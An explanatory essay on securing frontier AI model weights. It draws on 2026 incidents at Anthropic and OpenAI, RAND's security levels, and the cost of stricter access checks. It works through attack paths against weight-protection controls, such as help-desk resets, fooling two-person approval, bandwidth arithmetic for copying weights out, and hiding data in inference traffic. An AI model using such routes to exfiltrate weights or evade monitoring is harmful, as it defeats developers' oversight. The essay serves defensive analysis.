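The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program use a model over the internet. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time. The route was open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. An outsider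 tipped off Anthropic, which contained the problem within 90 minutes.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes unauthorised users who reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. This may be the same incident. The contractors could query the model but did not obtain its weights, so Anthropic could end their access by closing the route, which would not have worked against a stolen copy.

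In October 2026 American prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), he also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. The charge doesn't establish that he did it, and his lawyers did not respond to a request for comment.

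If the allegations are true, MFA would have made no difference, because the engineer was allowed to be in the building and use the search tool. A caller who took over an ordinary employee's account might be able to use the same tool.

### Between an employee's account and the weights

Suppose a caller persuades a help desk to reset a research engineer's login. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten controls that protect its model weights, and the list shows what the caller would still have to overcome to reach them.

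Anthropic's staff log in with hardware security keys, but a caller can get past these if the help-desk agent registers the caller's own key during the reset. Systems that contain model weights accept logins only from approved devices that Anthropic manages, so the caller would also need control of the engineer's work computer. Anthropic allows only pre-approved software to run on employees' devices, which should stop someone from installing an unapproved remote-control program during a phone call.

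At Anthropic, an attacker who controlled an employee's laptop would still need permission to reach the model weights, and a second employee has to approve each request. High-privilege logins expire after an hour, which limits how long a stolen one is useful. Anthropic also rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, so an attacker can't simply copy a session token and use it elsewhere.

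Other controls apply after someone gains access. Anthropic separates its more sensitive systems from the rest, monitors them centrally, and blocks anyone from writing weights to storage outside its perimeter. It also limits how fast data can leave.

Two-person approval is probably the step most exposed to deception, because the request may come from a familiar colleague's real account. If approvers accept one bad request in 20, an attacker who can ask 14 of them has about an even chance of getting approval. As with a manager's approval of a reset, the control works much better if the approver has to speak to the requester, and if a refusal alerts the security team before the attacker can ask someone else.

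Anthropic has since tightened some of these controls. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April. The company cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. An attacker who takes over an account without standing access still needs approval to reach the weights or customer data.

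OpenAI has published less detail. It told reporters that its main code repository does not contain its model weights and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, according to AsiaOne. But five people familiar with its practices said that anyone with access to the main repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have protected it a little, but an AI agent can now search it quickly.

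Separating the weights from the code doesn't protect research methods. A document explaining how to train a better model may be very valuable to a competitor, and an intruder can read it on the screen. Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI's internal code in July 2026. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) presents the break-in as evidence of how vulnerable these companies are.

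### How long a model takes to copy

Weights have one helpful property for a defender, which is their size. Anthropic calls its own "multi-terabyte". A model with a trillion learned numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The time to copy it out is

time = size in bits ÷ bits per second allowed out

A thief could shorten the transfer by storing each number in the model less precisely. Cutting each number from 16 bits to four makes the file a quarter of the size but somewhat reduces the stolen model's quality.

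| Outbound limit | Full 2 TB file | Reduced 0.5 TB file |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

The limit has to apply to the whole environment. If each of 20 servers may send 100 megabits per second, an attacker who controls them all can send 2 gigabits per second.

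A cap on outbound traffic slows a transfer, but this helps only if somebody notices it, so the company also needs an alarm. Mandiant's median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days. For copying the reduced file to take longer than that, the company would have to limit total outbound traffic to about 3.3 megabits per second. The median for espionage was 122 days, which would require a limit of about 0.4 megabits per second. A company should, however, detect a steady transfer from its most sensitive systems much sooner than a typical intrusion.

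Servers that answer users can't block all outbound data, because they have to send the answers. A service producing a million tokens (short pieces of text) per second, at about four bytes each, would send 32 megabits per second of legitimate traffic. An intruder who could hide stolen data in 1% of that traffic would need about 19 months to send 2 terabytes, or less time with a larger share.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking a model's outputs, aiming to increase the time needed for covert theft of its weights from minutes and hours to days and years. Anthropic has built a prototype on its production systems that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights, according to the October 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. *AI Security Priorities* goes further and proposes hardware that would itself protect the weights.

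These measures don't stop someone from walking out with a storage drive. In October, Anthropic added goals for physical security at its data centres, as it builds more of its own.

### Ranking defences by the attacker they stop

In 2024 the American research institute RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which set out five security levels. Each level corresponds to the strongest kind of attacker that a system should usually withstand. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* summarises them as follows:

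| Level | What the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort or no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the very best of those institutions |

Developers differ widely in the security they promise. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some commit to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public security commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which adopts RAND's recommendations only "if and when" the developer's models prove proficient at certain dangerous tasks. An attacker who got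 in just before that point would face weaker defences and might steal a model nearly as capable as one that triggers the stronger ones.

The history of Lapsus$ suggests a problem with ranking defences this way. RAND describes second-level attackers as roughly one capable person working for several weeks with up to $10,000. The Cyber Safety Review Board estimated that starting a Lapsus$-style attack would cost even less, so by budget, at least, the group belonged near the bottom of the scale. It still got into Microsoft and Nvidia, which had probably prepared for much stronger opponents. A company that can stop an expert with a new exploit can therefore still be breached by a teenager with a phone, so its ability to stop high-ranked attackers is weak evidence that it can stop lower-ranked ones.

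But RAND's levels measure protection against the theft of weights, which takes more than getting into a company. Lapsus$ took only some source code from Microsoft and changed nothing at Okta. Neither case shows that the group could have passed a second approval, a device check and a cap on outbound data. The MGM attack comes closer to showing this, because by ALPHV's account the attackers controlled administrator accounts in the company's login system. If a developer's main login system is also used to set who may approve access to weights, a help-desk reset could undermine several of these controls at once. A developer can prevent this by running a separate login system for the weights and allowing account recovery only in person.

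The levels are also meant to be cumulative. A system at SL3 should stop everything that a system at SL2 stops, so a company whose help desk resets accounts for strangers who can then reach the weights has not achieved SL3, however much it has spent on software security. This answers the objection by definition, but it is still hard in practice to know which level a company has reached. Test calls might reveal that a help desk agent skips the identity check when a caller sounds tired, which a list of controls won't show.

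States use deception too. In August 2023 Microsoft reported that a Russian state group had posed as technical support in Teams messages and asked targets to enter a number in their authenticator app. Verizon found social engineering in about a quarter of espionage incidents. A help desk that can resist teenage attackers has therefore also closed one of the easier routes open to a government, although a government can spend months preparing a more convincing story.

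A help desk agent can't tell whether a caller works for a government or a ransom gang, since both may tell the same story. This makes it awkward for AI developers to choose which threats to defend against by type of attacker. Anthropic, for example, designed its current security standard to stop most non-state attackers, but the standard doesn't cover state programmes that specifically target the company, including those that compromise insiders.

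Anthropic also leaves "sophisticated insiders" out of scope, and its definition of them raises a similar difficulty. It covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. An outside criminal who takes over one of these people's accounts is in scope, but has some of the access that makes the insider so hard to stop. The criminal lacks the insider's knowledge of the systems, though an internal AI tool might supply part of it.

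A useful measure of a company's security is what it would cost an attacker to steal its model weights by the cheapest route. That cost includes getting in, reaching the weights and copying them out. Suppose a software exploit costs $2 million, a successful phone call costs $50,000, and the later stages cost $1 million either way. The cheapest theft starts with a phone call and costs $1.05 million. Doubling the cost of the exploit would not change that total. Making calls ten times as expensive would raise it to $1.5 million, and doubling the cost of the later stages would raise it to $2.05 million.

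The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a developer responding to cases like Lapsus$ should fix its help desk, because doing so is cheap, and put most of its effort into the barriers around the model weights, because those work against every way in. RAND's levels still describe the goal reasonably well, but a company shouldn't treat its level as proof that weaker attackers can't get in.

Developers probably won't reach the highest security levels soon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years, and that developers lack the classified information about threats that governments have. Anthropic says that defending against the attackers it leaves out of scope would require more investment in security than it has made so far.

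### The cost of stricter checks

Every control on employees' access to model weights also delays researchers' experiments. The total delay is easy to underestimate because each check takes only a few minutes.

Suppose 1,000 researchers each make two requests a day that need a colleague's approval, and each approval takes five minutes. Approvers would spend about 167 hours a day on these requests, the full-time work of 21 employees. If only 50 people needed access to the model weights, approvals would take about eight hours a day, the work of one employee. Restricting access first therefore makes the checks practical, and approvers who get fewer requests are more likely to read them.

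Complete isolation is more disruptive. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that, after early discussions, it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. By October it was running real work in prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity, but it had not put matching effort into physical security. It planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon, but hadn't published how much slower the work became. If isolation cut the output of a team of 500 researchers by a tenth, it would be like losing 50 of them, and a competitor that accepted more risk would avoid that loss.

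Some former employees think competition prevents AI companies from slowing down for security. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to AsiaOne. *The New York Times* reported a similar attitude in a different area of OpenAI's security, the testing of new models. Two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring and securing its newest models during tests, and executives answered that the tests had to go ahead quickly to meet release dates (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, The Straits Times, 2026).

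Both companies have since given up some speed to improve security. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new product features, and let that work take priority over research where necessary. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. At OpenAI, a senior executive reassigned a quarter of production engineers to security infrastructure in August, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and is one of the most targeted organisations in the world. A temporary push can replace old systems and remove unneeded access, but a company that keeps hiring thousands of people will have to continue removing access after the push ends.

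Stricter checks also make a company less open. Researchers who can read each other's code find mistakes and reuse good ideas, and people working on safety need to know what other teams are training. A company that shows each person only their own project loses some of these benefits. It could keep part of them by sharing finished work widely and limiting unfinished training methods to the people who use them.

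Removing researchers' names from papers would make it harder for callers to choose targets, but it would take away credit that researchers value and that helps companies recruit. It would also do little to protect researchers whose names are already public. Protecting well-known researchers' accounts more strictly, for instance by allowing resets only in person, would have fewer drawbacks.

By January 2027 Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work, with AI searching them for concerning behaviour by employees, AI models and attackers. These searches could catch an intruder who uses a real account in an unusual way. They could also make honest employees wary of investigating a problem outside their own team, since that may look like spying.

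Publishing security plans lets outsiders judge them but also informs attackers, so Anthropic removes some details from its public roadmap and shares the full version with all full-time employees. At the end of September that would have meant about 5,300 people, and a caller who took over any one of their accounts might be able to read the full roadmap.
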